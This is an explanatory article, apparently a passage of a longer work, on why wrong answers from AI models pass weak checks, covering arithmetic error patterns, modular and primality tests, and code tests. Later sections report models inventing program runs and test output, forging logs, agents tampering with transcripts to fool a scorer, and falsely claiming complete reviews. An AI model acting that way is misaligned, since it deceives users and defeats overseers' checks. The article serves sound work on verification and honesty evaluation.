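In the later paper *Learning the greatest common divisor*, Charton (2023) trained transformers to find the largest number that divides two given integers. With numbers written in base 10, the model was right for 84.7% of random pairs, but it reliably found only 13 of the possible answers from 1 to 100. These were products of powers of 2 and 5, the primes that divide 10, because the last digits of a number show whether such products divide it. For other pairs, the model gave the largest of the answers it had learned that divides both numbers, such as 5 when the correct answer was 15. Its wrong answers were therefore still common divisors, a property that a checker might well test.

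Wrong answers that follow this rule always divide both inputs, so a checker that tested only for this would accept practically every one of them. On Charton's second test set, where the correct answers from 1 to 100 are equally common, it would report nearly 100% accuracy for a model whose true accuracy is about 13%. Requiring a certificate that no common divisor is larger than the answer would fix this. For 30 and 45, the equation 15 = 45 − 30 is such a certificate, because it shows that any number dividing both must also divide 15.

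Similar errors occur in algebra. A Gröbner basis is a set of polynomials, in a convenient form, that has the same common solutions as an original set. *Learning to Compute Gröbner Bases* (2023) lists failures of a transformer trained to compute these bases, and many differ from the true basis in only one or two terms. In one, the correct basis modulo 7 is *x* − 3*y*² + 1 and *y*³ − 2, and the model replaced the second polynomial with *y*³ − 2*y*² − 2. Its answer is still a valid Gröbner basis, because the leading terms *x* and *y*³ share no variable, but it belongs to a different system of equations.

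### Wrong loop lengths in the Collatz sequence

*Transformers know more than they can tell* (Charton and Narayanan, November 2025) traces most of a model's errors to a specific wrong calculation. The task comes from the Collatz sequence, which replaces an even number *n* by *n*/2 and an odd one by (3*n* + 1)/2. Starting from an odd number, a "long step" applies the odd rule until the result is even, then halves until it is odd again. From 37, for example, the odd rule gives 56, and three halvings give 28, 14 and 7, so the answer is 7. The calculation has two loops, and the model must work out how many times to run each.

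Charton and Narayanan trained 56 models, one for each number base from 2 to 57, on about 300 million examples each. Accuracy ranged from 25% in base 3 to 99.7% in bases 16, 24 and 32. Each model's accuracy jumped when it learned to handle another pair of loop lengths. For inputs that needed longer loops, the models generally did the right arithmetic but stopped at the longest loops they had learned. A model that had learned only one halving would turn 37 into 28, four times the correct answer. Charton and Narayanan attribute more than 90% of failures to wrong loop lengths.

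In most odd bases, around 70% of the wrong answers were the right answer multiplied by 2, 4, 8 or another power of two. The inputs ran up to a trillion, so these matches are very unlikely to be chance. They are much stronger evidence that the model was calculating than a list of eigenvalues with the right sum.

All correct answers are odd, but whether a parity check would catch the errors depends on the base. In base 27, it would have caught 88% of them, because a number halved too few times is still even. In even bases, the last digit alone shows whether a number is odd, and the models almost always ended their answers with an odd digit. In base 26, 56% of the errors were close to the right answer times a power of two. Nearly all of these differed from that product by a small odd number, often 1 or 13, so they were odd and would pass the parity check even though the model had halved too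 few times.

The rare errors of the best models would be even harder to catch with partial checks. In base 24, 93% of the wrong answers were within 3% of the correct value. In one ten-digit example, the first five and last three digits were right, so the answer was close to the correct value and had the correct remainder when divided by 24, 24² or 24³.

### Roughly right or fabricated

Charton concluded from the matrix experiments that such models do not "hallucinate absurd solutions" and stay "roughly right" when they fail. The inversion results support this, since 99.6% of all answers were within 25% of the true inverse. The evidence is weaker for diagonalization. When Charton widened the tolerance from 5% to 25% in the 2021 study, accuracy rose only from 91.1% to 95.6%, so about half of the answers that failed at 5% also failed at 25%. Those answers had the right eigenvalues, but their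 eigenvectors did not come close to diagonalizing the matrix.

Agarwal and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about general language models. Those models' wrong eigenvalue lists often added up to the correct trace, but Agarwal and colleagues called the lists fabricated. The two conclusions are compatible because they rest on different evidence. Charton's models preserved the eigenvalues even in their wrong answers, and a single number separated nearly all their successes from their failures. The general language models gave wrong eigenvalues with no supporting calculation.

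Charton's models were also trained differently, on tens of millions of solved examples of one problem, and could produce only answers in the required format. They could not decline to answer, describe a method or claim to have used a program, so the idea of presenting a made-up answer as a calculated one hardly applies to them. A general language model learns from text of every kind, in which a confident answer can follow a question whether or not anyone worked it out. Charton and Narayanan trace the difference to the training data, arguing that language models hallucinate when plausibility is a poor guide to truth, while supervised models learn only from true statements.

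Training on true statements does not guarantee orderly errors, however. When Charton trained the divisor models on examples in which every greatest common divisor was equally common, the rules that had explained their predictions no longer fully did so. The failure analyses also used test problems drawn the same way as the training examples, and their findings may not apply to other kinds of matrices. A model trained on the usual random matrices solved none of the matrices with only positive eigenvalues to within a 2% tolerance.

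Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose a third explanation, which involves neither approximation nor invention. Small errors in a model's attention, the mechanism that selects which earlier symbols to use, build up over a long task until one of them changes the output. They derived a formula with two adjustable numbers from this idea and tested it against the accuracy of three large language models on eight repetitive tasks, including reversing lists and repeated multiplication and addition. Over about 200,000 prompts, the formula fitted well in most cases but failed completely in one. They offer their explanation as an alternative to the claim that reasoning collapses on long problems. It could explain why a language model goes wrong partway through expanding a determinant, but not why it would stop calculating and report the output of a program it never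 ran.

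## Multiplication errors with the right size and parity

Some general language models give wrong answers that are close to the truth in specific ways, as Charton's small transformers do. In *Close enough?*, which appeared in October, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five small open models 16,991 multiplication problems. When one of them, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-2B, got the tens digit wrong, the digit it wrote nearly always had the same parity as the correct one.

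### Wrong tens digits of the right parity

The problems ranged from one-digit by one-digit to three-digit by four-digit multiplication. Bolton and colleagues used all 8,991 pairs of factors with up to two digits each and drew 8,000 larger problems at random. Each prompt contained only the two factors, a multiplication sign and an equals sign. The models could write at most ten tokens (short pieces of text), so they had no room to write out intermediate steps.

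Qwen3.5-2B solved 56.4% of the problems, and its wrong answers differed from the true product by 1.1% on average. They contained 3,542 wrong tens digits, of which 92.7% had the same parity as the correct digit (both odd or both even). Random guessing would give 44.4%, because only four of the nine possible wrong digits share the correct digit's parity. A habit of writing even digits cannot explain the difference, because the correct digit was even in only 49.5% of these cases.

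The small average error is less informative, since it partly follows from which digits were wrong. On problems with factors of up to two digits, the model gave about 3,000 wrong answers, 2,920 of which had the wrong tens digit. An error in the tens digit alone changes a product by at most 90, while the average product of two two-digit numbers is about 3,000.

A size check would still have missed most of these errors, as the norm bound does for eigenvalues. The wrong answers were off by no more than 1.1% on average, so at most 22% of them could have been off by more than 5%. A checker with a 5% tolerance would have accepted at least 78% of the wrong answers and given a score of about 90% or more.

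### Digit position, carries and model size

The parity pattern depends on the column. Among wrong last digits, 89.8% had the right parity, but the model's preference for even last digits would alone produce 79.1%. The model got only 26.5% of products of two three-digit numbers right. In those products, the pattern appeared in the hundreds column, where 91% of 1,670 wrong digits had the right parity. In the thousands column, the rate did not differ significantly from chance. In the ten-thousands and hundred-thousands columns, 64% and 85% of the wrong digits were off by one, which always changes the parity. Only the largest problems have digits in those columns, so these figures rest on fewer cases.

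Accuracy fell as more columns produced a carry. The largest problems did not allow this comparison because too few of them were free of carries. Bolton and colleagues did not report whether carries also weaken the parity pattern.

The pattern also varied widely between models:

| Model, from most to least accurate | Wrong tens digits with the right parity | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 69.5% | 60.8% |
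| Qwen3.5-2B | 92.7% | 56.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 67.9% | 50.4% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 44.0% | 28.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.2% | 25.0% |

The larger Qwen3.5 model was less accurate than the smaller one, but its errors had the correct parity more often. Two models are too few to establish a trend with size. Errors from the Llama and Gemma models had the correct parity only at chance rates, perhaps because their answers to the larger problems were close to guesses. Llama's tokenizer encodes numbers of up to three digits as single tokens, but putting spaces between the digits did not raise its rate above chance.

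Bolton and colleagues tested no large models, and studies of large models have examined either other kinds of error or only accuracy. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and other models add pairs of numbers with up to 100 digits. Two kinds of error explained 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. In one, the model carried when a column added up to 9, or failed to carry when it added up to 10, which makes the next digit wrong by one and so changes its parity. In the other, the model misaligned the two numbers before adding, which usually makes the leading digits wrong. Raju and Netrapalli had Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek R1 multiply 7869 by increasingly long numbers, but they analyzed accuracy and not parity.

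Newer models make few errors at these sizes. *LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025), an informal test, gave each model seven multiplications five times each, the hardest with two nine-digit factors. In the June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each got all 35 answers right.

### Why a wrong carry does not explain the pattern

Bolton and colleagues had set out to test an explanation that Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave for addition in *The Shape of Addition*, which studied how Qwen3-4B adds three ten-digit numbers. In their account, the model estimates how much value flows into a column from the columns to its right, which they call the carry potential, and rounds it down to get the carry. A carry potential of 1.98 should give a carry of 1, but a little noise can push the estimate past 2 and make the digit one too high. Errors should therefore cluster where the carry potential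 is close to a whole number, as Wen and colleagues found.

In two-digit multiplication, the same formula fitted the error rates worse than a flat line, perhaps partly because the carry potential is much larger and more variable. It stays below 3 in three-number addition but reaches 17 in 99 × 99. The parity result also counts against explaining the errors by off-by-one carries, because these change the parity of the digit. At most 7.3% of Qwen3.5-2B's wrong tens digits can have been off by one.

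### Easy digits at both ends

A worked example shows how much each digit of a product depends on. Number the digits of the factors *a* and *b* from the right, starting at 0. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, write the calculation for column *k* as follows:

*s*ₖ = the sum of all products *a*ᵢ*b*ⱼ with *i* + *j* = *k*

digit = (*s*ₖ + incoming carry) mod 10

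outgoing carry = (*s*ₖ + incoming carry)/10, rounded down

For 4783 × 6291, this gives:

| Column | Sum of digit products | With incoming carry | Digit | Outgoing carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Tens | 27 + 8 = 35 | 35 | 5 | 3 |
| Hundreds | 6 + 72 + 7 = 85 | 88 | 8 | 8 |
| Thousands | 18 + 16 + 63 + 4 = 101 | 109 | 9 | 10 |
| Ten thousands | 48 + 14 + 36 = 98 | 108 | 8 | 10 |
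| Hundred thousands | 42 + 8 = 50 | 60 | 0 | 6 |
| Millions | 24 | 30 | 0 | 3 |

The last carry gives the leading 3, so the product is 30,089,853. Its last digit depends on one digit product, while its thousands digit depends on ten and the carries between them. In principle the leading digits depend on all sixteen digit products, but a rough estimate is usually enough to find them. Here, rounding the factors gives 4800 × 6300 = 30,240,000, which also begins with 30.

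*Faith and Fate* (2023) measures this difference by how much of the uncertainty about one digit of the product is removed by knowing other digits. Knowing the last digits of the two factors removes all the uncertainty about the product's last digit but only about 10% of the uncertainty about its tens digit, and no other pair of digits removes more of the uncertainty about the tens digit.

The parity of a product's tens digit is much easier to find than the digit itself. A number's remainder on division by 20 determines its last digit and whether its tens digit is odd, and the remainder of a product depends only on the remainders of its factors. For 4783 and 6291, the remainders are 3 and 11. Their product is 33, which leaves 13 when divided by 20, so the answer must end in 3 and have an odd tens digit. This method would need only a 20 × 20 table of remainders, while finding the exact last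 two digits would need a 100 × 100 table. Bolton and colleagues did not test whether Qwen3.5-2B had learned anything like this.

Models trained on multiplication tend to learn the outer digits of the product first. Deng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on products of three- to five-digit numbers. Accuracy exceeded 95% for the first and last digits and fell to about 10% in the middle. Zhao and colleagues trained transformers to multiply numbers of up to 40 digits by a single digit. The models learned the last digit quickly and the others in order, starting from the first. Bai and colleagues trained small transformers to multiply pairs of four-digit numbers. These models learned the first digit and the last two early, then the hundreds digit, but never the remaining four. They solved under 1% of problems,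 and a model with six times as many layers did no better.

Such models can learn the middle digits, however. Bai and colleagues reached 100% accuracy with the same small design by including the written steps in the training examples at first and gradually removing them. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small transformer that formed an explicit internal representation of the incoming carry when the answer format put a space before each digit.

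The last digit can also be hard to predict. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) reports that two Llama 2 models confidently and correctly predicted the first digit of a product but could not predict its last digit, which required only one entry from the multiplication table. An answer of the right size with a wrong last digit would pass a magnitude check, but a parity check would catch it about half the time.

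### Size and exact digits inside the model

The clearest evidence that a model can work out size and exact digits separately comes from addition. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum at about 92, and another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together they gave 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

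The researchers also intervened in the second pathway by replacing the internal feature for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9" in a text where the model had to add 36 to 1959. The prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, so the last digit changed while the size stayed nearly right. This is good evidence for these cases, but Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

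Later work on Llama 3.1 8B found separate signals for parity. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a 2026 post from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that the model represents a number by its position on several circles, which correspond to the number's remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. For 17, these remainders are 1, 2, 7 and 17. The model adds on each circle separately. Goodfire suggests that positions on the largest circle are imprecise, so the parity signal helps to tell 17 from 16 and 18, but calls this an open question. The underlying paper, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), identifies 28 neurons that compute these sums and fall into separate groups for different circles.

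A model that loses track of the exact digit but keeps its parity should make errors like those of Qwen3.5-2B. Bolton and colleagues propose a similar explanation, that the model tracks parity more reliably than the exact digit. In the multiplication model that Bai and colleagues trained successfully, the internal states for the ten digits form a prism, with the five even digits at one end and the five odd digits at the other. Mistaking a digit for another at the same end would preserve parity.

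For Qwen3.5-2B, this explanation is inferred from the model's answers, since Bolton and colleagues did not look inside the model. Kantamneni and Tegmark provide the most direct link between addition and multiplication in general language models. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, they found that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix that has a strong causal role in addition and is "also causally relevant" to multiplication. However, having parity signals for addition may not be enough to produce the pattern, because Llama 3.1 8B has them, but its smaller relative Llama-3.2-3B preserved parity in multiplication no more often than chance.

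### Slips and inventions with the same properties

Correct size and parity are not enough to show whether a model fabricated its answer. Qwen3.5-2B, like Charton's models, gave only answers, so the evidence does not justify calling its errors confabulations.

A model can also produce a wrong product with the right size and parity by miscalculating, without inventing anything. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, trained small models to multiply four-digit numbers in written steps and studied their errors, which included missed and extra carries. In one example modeled on such errors, a model computing 1234 × 5678 adds 9,872 + 86,380 and gets 106,252 instead of 96,252. If every later step is correct, the final answer is 7,016,652, which is 10,000 (0.14%) too high but has the correct last four digits and therefore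 the correct parity.

A model's claims about its method are better evidence of confabulation, even when its answer is correct. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59. It described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1, but they had traced a different process. According to sanand0, DeepSeek V3 said it had double-checked its products with a "reliable computational tool" that it had made up.

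### A false product that passes casting out nines

Suppose a model gives 30,090,033 for 4783 × 6291. This is 180 too high, an error of 0.0006%. The last digit, 3, is correct, and the tens digit is odd, as it should be.

The false answer also passes casting out nines, a medieval check on arithmetic. A number and the sum of its digits leave the same remainder on division by 9, so one can multiply the factors' digit sums and compare the remainder with that of the answer. The digits of 4783 add up to 22, which leaves 4, and those of 6291 add up to 18, which leaves 0. The correct product must therefore leave 4 × 0 = 0, and so does the false answer, whose digits add up to 18.

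The same method with 11 exposes the error. To find a remainder modulo 11, one alternately adds and subtracts the digits, starting from the right. For 4783 this gives 3 − 8 + 7 − 4 = −2, equivalent to 9, and for 6291 it gives −12, equivalent to 10. The product of these remainders is 90, which leaves 2, so the correct answer must also leave 2. The false answer leaves 3 − 3 + 0 − 0 + 9 − 0 + 0 − 3 = 6.

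A wrong answer passes a check modulo *m* exactly when *m* divides the error. If the wrong answer has the correct last digit and its tens digit has the correct parity, the error is a multiple of 20, so further checks modulo 2, 4, 5 or 10 won't catch it. The smallest such error that also passes casting out nines is 180.

Casting out nines works well against simpler errors. If only the tens digit is wrong and its parity is right, the error is 20, 40, 60 or 80 in either direction, and none of these is divisible by 9. A single missed carry in an otherwise correct calculation changes the answer by a power of ten, which is not divisible by 9 either. The check would also reject the false product 7,016,652. A check on the last digit misses all of these errors. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) reports that when Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its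 errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100, which also leave the last digit unchanged.

### Several moduli, or one random prime

Checks modulo numbers without a common factor reinforce one another, because an error must be a multiple of all of them to survive. Combined with a bound on the size, they can even become complete. Rounding both factors down and up to the nearest ten shows that 4783 × 6291 lies between 4780 × 6290 = 30,066,200 and 4790 × 6300 = 30,177,000. There are 110,800 wrong whole numbers in that range, and each further check leaves fewer of them:

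| Check added | Wrong answers that still pass |
|---|---|
| Between the two bounds | 110,800 |
| Last digit and parity of the tens digit | 5,539 |
| Modulo 9 | 615 |
| Modulo 11 | 55 |
| Modulo 7 | 7 |
| Modulo 13 | 0 |

An error that passed all the checks would have to be a multiple of 20 × 9 × 11 × 7 × 13 = 180,180, which is more than the width of the range, so the checks are sufficient together even though each tests only a necessary condition.

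Someone who knows a checker's fixed moduli can add their product to the true answer and get a wrong answer that passes. Drawing a random prime after the answer is submitted prevents this, as drawing a random point does for eigenvalues. *Lecture Notes on Fingerprinting & Applications* (2007) explains the principle using two copies of a large database, comparing them by treating each as a huge number and exchanging only its remainder modulo a random prime. Equal numbers always pass, while different numbers pass only if the prime divides their difference, which has few prime factors compared with the number of primes available. For files of about a megabyte and a random prime of up to 32 bits, the chance of missing a difference is below 0.35%.

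If the correct product has eight digits and the claimed answer has at most eight, the error is below 100 million. At most three different three-digit primes can divide it, because the four smallest, 101, 103, 107 and 109, multiply to more than 121 million. There are 143 three-digit primes, so the chance that a wrong answer passes a check with one drawn at random is at most 3/143, or 2.1%. With three independent draws, the chance of passing every check is below one in 100,000. These bounds hold for every possible error, including errors that a model tends to make, whereas the one-in-nine figure for casting out nines is an average over evenly spread errors.

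### Exact recomputation

Modular checks add little when a computer is checking the product of four-digit factors, because it can multiply them exactly and compare every digit, which catches any error. They save work when the numbers are very long or when a person checks by hand.

Recomputation must be exact, however. JavaScript's ordinary number format stores every whole number exactly only up to about 9 quadrillion, and the product of the two nine-digit factors in sanand0's test is about 122 quadrillion. In the original run of May 2025, JavaScript rounded the reference answer, so a checker that compared every digit would have rejected the correct product. The update corrected the reference answer, but sanand0 did not rerun the older models.

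The checker should also do the multiplication itself rather than rely on the model's access to a calculator. Bie and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro still made some addition errors when it could run code, because it sometimes skipped the tool or miscopied the result.

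## A "prime" number with an invented test

In April 2025, the research lab Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, by Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues. It describes a conversation in which a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 gave a user a number, supposedly a random prime, that was divisible by 3. When the user questioned the number, o3 claimed to have overwhelming statistical evidence that it was prime. Pressed further, o3 claimed that a program had confirmed the result and displayed the program's supposed output, including performance figures, although it had no tool for running code.

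When the user pointed this out, o3 still said that it had run the program. It blamed a typing error, then claimed that a clipboard glitch had replaced the real prime. It said it could no longer recover that prime because it had closed the interpreter. With each explanation, o3 accounted for the wrong number without admitting that it had invented the test, and the user could not check any of them.

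The invented test was a second confabulation, separate from the number. It is easier to establish than most because a model without a code tool cannot have run a program. The same reasoning applies to the models whose answers falsely reported running software when they abandoned the eigenvalue problems of Agarwal and colleagues.

Chowdhury and colleagues collected more than 1,000 conversations with o3. Some came from human testers and others from AI investigator agents, language models that question another model to draw out a particular behavior. They counted 71 claims by o3 that it had run code on its own laptop and 352 invented justifications for code it had supposedly run. In one conversation, o3 said it had used a 2021 MacBook Pro "outside of ChatGPT".

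These counts show that the prime number was not an isolated accident, but they are not rates. The figure of about 7% from dividing 71 by 1,000 depends on how many of the conversations called for a program and how hard the testers pressed for details. A request for a recipe, for example, gives o3 no occasion to make such a claim.

### Testing the number

Every prime above 5 ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9, but so do 40% of all whole numbers. A number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is, so adding up the digits was enough to reject o3's answer. About 27% of whole numbers pass both the last-digit and digit-sum checks. The estimate for large numbers in *Primality Testing* (Valiant, 2026) implies that slightly more than 1% of the numbers below 2¹²⁸ are prime, so about 96% of those that pass both checks are not prime.

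Fermat's test is much stronger. If *n* is prime and *x* is any whole number from 1 to *n* − 1, then *x*ⁿ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 on division by *n*. The checker draws *x* at random and rejects *n* if the remainder is anything else. Repeated squaring makes this fast even when *n* has hundreds of digits. For example, 91 ends in 1 and has a digit sum of 10. With *x* = 2, the remainder is 64, which shows that 91 is not prime, but with *x* = 3 the remainder is 1 and 91 passes.

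For most composite numbers (those that are not prime), at least half of the possible values of *x* show that the number is composite, so repeating Fermat's test a few times is enough. The exceptions are the Carmichael numbers, which pass for every *x* that shares no factor with them. The smallest is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. The digit-sum check rejects 561, whose digits add up to 12, but it accepts the Carmichael number 1729 = 7 × 13 × 19. Repeating Fermat's test eventually rejects both, because *x* is likely to share one of their small factors. If a Carmichael number has only large factors, it passes for almost every *x*, and repetition hardly helps.

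The Miller–Rabin test closes this gap by examining the steps leading to *x*ⁿ⁻¹. Modulo a prime, only 1 and −1 have a square equal to 1. For 91, the checker writes 90 as 2 × 45 and computes 3⁴⁵, which leaves 27 modulo 91. Squaring 27 gives 729 = 8 × 91 + 1, which leaves 1. Since 27 is neither 1 nor 90 (the equivalent of −1), 91 cannot be prime, although it passed Fermat's test with the same *x*. *Miller-Rabin (for MIT 18.434)* (vEnhance, 2016) shows in the same way that 561 is not prime. Starting from *x* = 245, repeated squaring produces 67, and 67² leaves 1 modulo 561.

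Counting the values of *x* from 1 to *n* − 1 that let a number pass shows how the tests differ:

| Number | Last digit | Digit sum | Fermat: share of *x* that pass | Miller–Rabin: share of *x* that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91 = 7 × 13 | passes | passes | 40% | 20% |
| 561 = 3 × 11 × 17 | passes | fails | 57% | 2% |
| 1729 = 7 × 13 × 19 | passes | passes | 75% | 9% |
| 97 (prime) | passes | passes | 100% | 100% |

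A prime always passes Miller–Rabin. Valiant proves that, once separate checks have handled even numbers and powers of primes, a composite number passes one round with probability at most 1/2. As with Freivalds' test, 20 rounds bring the chance of a false acceptance below one in a million. In 2002, Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena found a complete check that needs no random numbers and whose running time grows only as a power of the number of digits. According to vEnhance, people still use Miller–Rabin in practice because the 2002 method is slow.

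### A certificate for a prime

A model could also supply a certificate with its prime *n*. The kind Vaughan Pratt described in 1975 consists of a number *x* and the prime factors of *n* − 1.

For 97, the certificate is *x* = 5 with the factors 2 and 3, since 96 = 2⁵ × 3. The checker computes three remainders modulo 97, which are 1 for 5⁹⁶, 96 for 5⁴⁸ and 35 for 5³². The smallest positive exponent that gives a remainder of 1 must divide 96, and every smaller divisor of 96 also divides 48 or 32. If that exponent were less than 96, then 5⁴⁸ or 5³² would also have left 1. The powers from 5¹ to 5⁹⁶ therefore leave 96 different remainders, none of which shares a factor greater than 1 with 97. Those remainders are all the numbers from 1 to 96, so 97 is prime.

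For a larger prime, the certificate must also include a smaller certificate of the same kind for each listed factor of *n* − 1, to prove that the factor is prime. These factors can be very hard to find, but they are easy to check. A composite number has no valid certificate, however the model arrived at it.

### Why a reported test adds nothing

The user could not confirm anything with the output that o3 displayed, so it was not a certificate. A test report is evidence that a number is prime only to the extent that such reports accompany primes more often than composites. If a model writes "passed" after every number it offers, the report doesn't change the odds that the number is prime.

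Suppose someone draws a number below 2¹²⁸ at random. By Valiant's estimate, it has at least a 1% chance of being prime, so the odds against it are at most 99 to 1. If it actually passes 20 rounds of Miller–Rabin, the odds that it is prime exceed 10,000 to 1. An invented report of the same 20 rounds leaves the original odds unchanged.

Users who can rerun the test don't need the report, because the rerun gives them their evidence. They should choose their own values of *x*. If a model reported that 91 had passed Fermat's test with *x* = 3, repeating that calculation would confirm the report even though 91 is not prime. Users who cannot rerun the test need some other reason to believe that it took place, such as a log.

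### Looking for the work in the log

Whether the number is prime and whether the model tested it are separate questions. A model can recall a prime from its training data and invent the test, or run a real test and then copy the number wrongly. Gemini 2.5 Pro miscopied results when it used code for addition, but o3 could not have made this kind of error. Checking only the number misses an invented test whenever the number happens to be prime, and checking only the log can let a composite number pass.

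The log must come from the software that runs the tools, not from the model's own text. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) counts 86 incidents of false claims of having done something and, separately, 53 of forged evidence such as fake terminal logs. In one forgery, a coding agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools) invented a history of changes to a program after causing a crash. The prime-number conversation contained both a false claim and forged output.

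A missing tool call shows that the work was not done, but the model may not be the only cause. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) reports that 13 models fabricated tool use in between 0% and 42.5% of their wrong runs. The commercial models produced 469 wrong runs without a tool call, and in 462 of them the model had written a tool request and a final answer together. The surrounding software prioritized the final answer and stopped before running the tool. The model had therefore written a predicted result, and a different interface might have prevented the error. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs with this software and in 93.5% with its native interface.

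Finding a tool call is not enough either, because the tool may have returned nothing usable. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and Paturi (2026) forced models to call tools that always failed, in 1,024 test items. They counted a response as dishonest if it asserted a value that the tool's output could not support, or declined while citing an invented rule or limitation. Overall, 14.1% of responses were dishonest. The rate was zero when the tool reported an error, but reached 45.3% when it reported success and returned an empty, corrupted or otherwise unusable value. The models seem to have responded to the success label more than to the missing data.

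A log check therefore has to compare each claim with what the tool returned. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) gives the example of a test runner that crashed, which does not justify a claim that the tests pass. The check also has to confirm that the model called the right kind of tool. OpenAI's March 2026 safety report on GPT-5.4 Thinking includes a test for "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", a deceptive behavior OpenAI had found in GPT-5.1 Thinking. A checker that only counted tool calls would give credit for the calculator call.

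The agent must not be able to alter the log. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) cites the evaluation group METR's investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some of the agents expected a scorer to inspect their transcripts and tried out ways to tamper with those transcripts. METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts.

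### Whether false claims of work have become rarer

Newer models make fewer false claims on the tests that developers repeat from one model to the next. OpenAI attributed o3's false claims about its actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. It responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. According to OpenAI's GPT-5 system card (the safety report published with the model), as cited by AEI, a Washington think tank, the share of responses with deceptive reasoning fell from about 4.8% for o3 to 2.1% for GPT-5-thinking. That measure includes deception other than false claims about work done, and it depends on another model to monitor the written reasoning. The monitor's flags were correct 81% of the time, and it caught 84% of the cases.

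OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures claimed work more directly. One test counts false reports in coding tasks, including reports of completed actions and verification. GPT-5.6 Sol made them about four times as often as GPT-6 Astra and nearly eight times as often as GPT-6 Sol. In another test, the model gets a question that normally requires a web search, but the search tool is unavailable. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to disclose that the tool was unavailable about ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty and left out its standard instructions against it, so these ratios are better evidence of differences between models than of how often users encounter false reports.

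Figures from Anthropic's system card show a similar pattern. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) cites a 4.6% rate of dishonest summaries of coding work for the two new models, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6.

Smyth and colleagues found much higher rates on longer work. They gave 12 models five review tasks, such as auditing the code of a billing service or checking a collection of mathematical proofs, and used the logs to determine which files each agent had opened. A file counted as opened if the log contained even one line unique to that file. Even so, the agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed that the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. Claude Fable 5 left 53 of its 100 reviews incomplete, and 40 of those were misleading in one of these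 two ways.

The contrasting figure and Fable 5's 4.6% could both be correct. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks large because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior. They refined the tasks mainly on Claude Opus, which may have made the results worse for Anthropic's models. Their percentages apply to demanding reviews, not to agents' work in general. The three GPT-5.6 models gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews, so the training OpenAI introduced after o3 had not solved the problem by then. Smyth and colleagues did not test GPT-6, so its improvement on OpenAI's own tests may or may not carry over to such reviews.

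The false reports also hid faulty work. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed even more, 76.8%, but their users knew that someone still had to read the remaining files.

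## Program code that passes its tests and is wrong

Code is easier to check than a claim about work already done, because anyone who receives a program can run it. The usual check is to run the program on a few inputs and compare the outputs with stored answers. The Python function below should return the median of a list, which is the middle value of the sorted list, or the average of the two middle values if the list has an even length.

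```
def median(values):
    return sorted(values)[len(values) // 2]
```

The function sorts the list and returns the item halfway along. It passes three tests, returning 7 for [7], 2 for [3, 1, 2] and 5 for [9, 4, 6, 1, 5]. It fails a fourth test, returning 3 for [1, 2, 3, 4] when the median is 2.5.

If the stored answers are right, every correct function passes all four tests. A function that passes them can still be wrong on an untested input, so passing proves that it is correct only if the tests cover every possible input. Five points were enough to compare the characteristic polynomials of five-by-five matrices, but two different programs can agree on any number of inputs.

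The median function carries out a real calculation but leaves out one case, a mistake a human programmer could easily make, so it is not a confabulation. A function that stored the three expected answers would also pass the first three tests, but would be much closer to an invention. Because the test results are identical, only reading the code or trying other inputs can tell the two functions apart. Most of the faulty code that researchers have examined closely resembles the median function, so the fact that this code passes tests is better evidence of weak tests than of fabrication.

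### HumanEval with 80 times as many tests

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) published an early measurement of this weakness in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* They examined HumanEval, a widely used set of 164 short Python problems with fewer than ten tests each on average. Their system, EvalPlus, raised the average to 764. ChatGPT wrote about 30 difficult inputs for each problem, and a program then altered them to produce more, for instance by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. To pass, a solution had to match a reference solution's output on every input.

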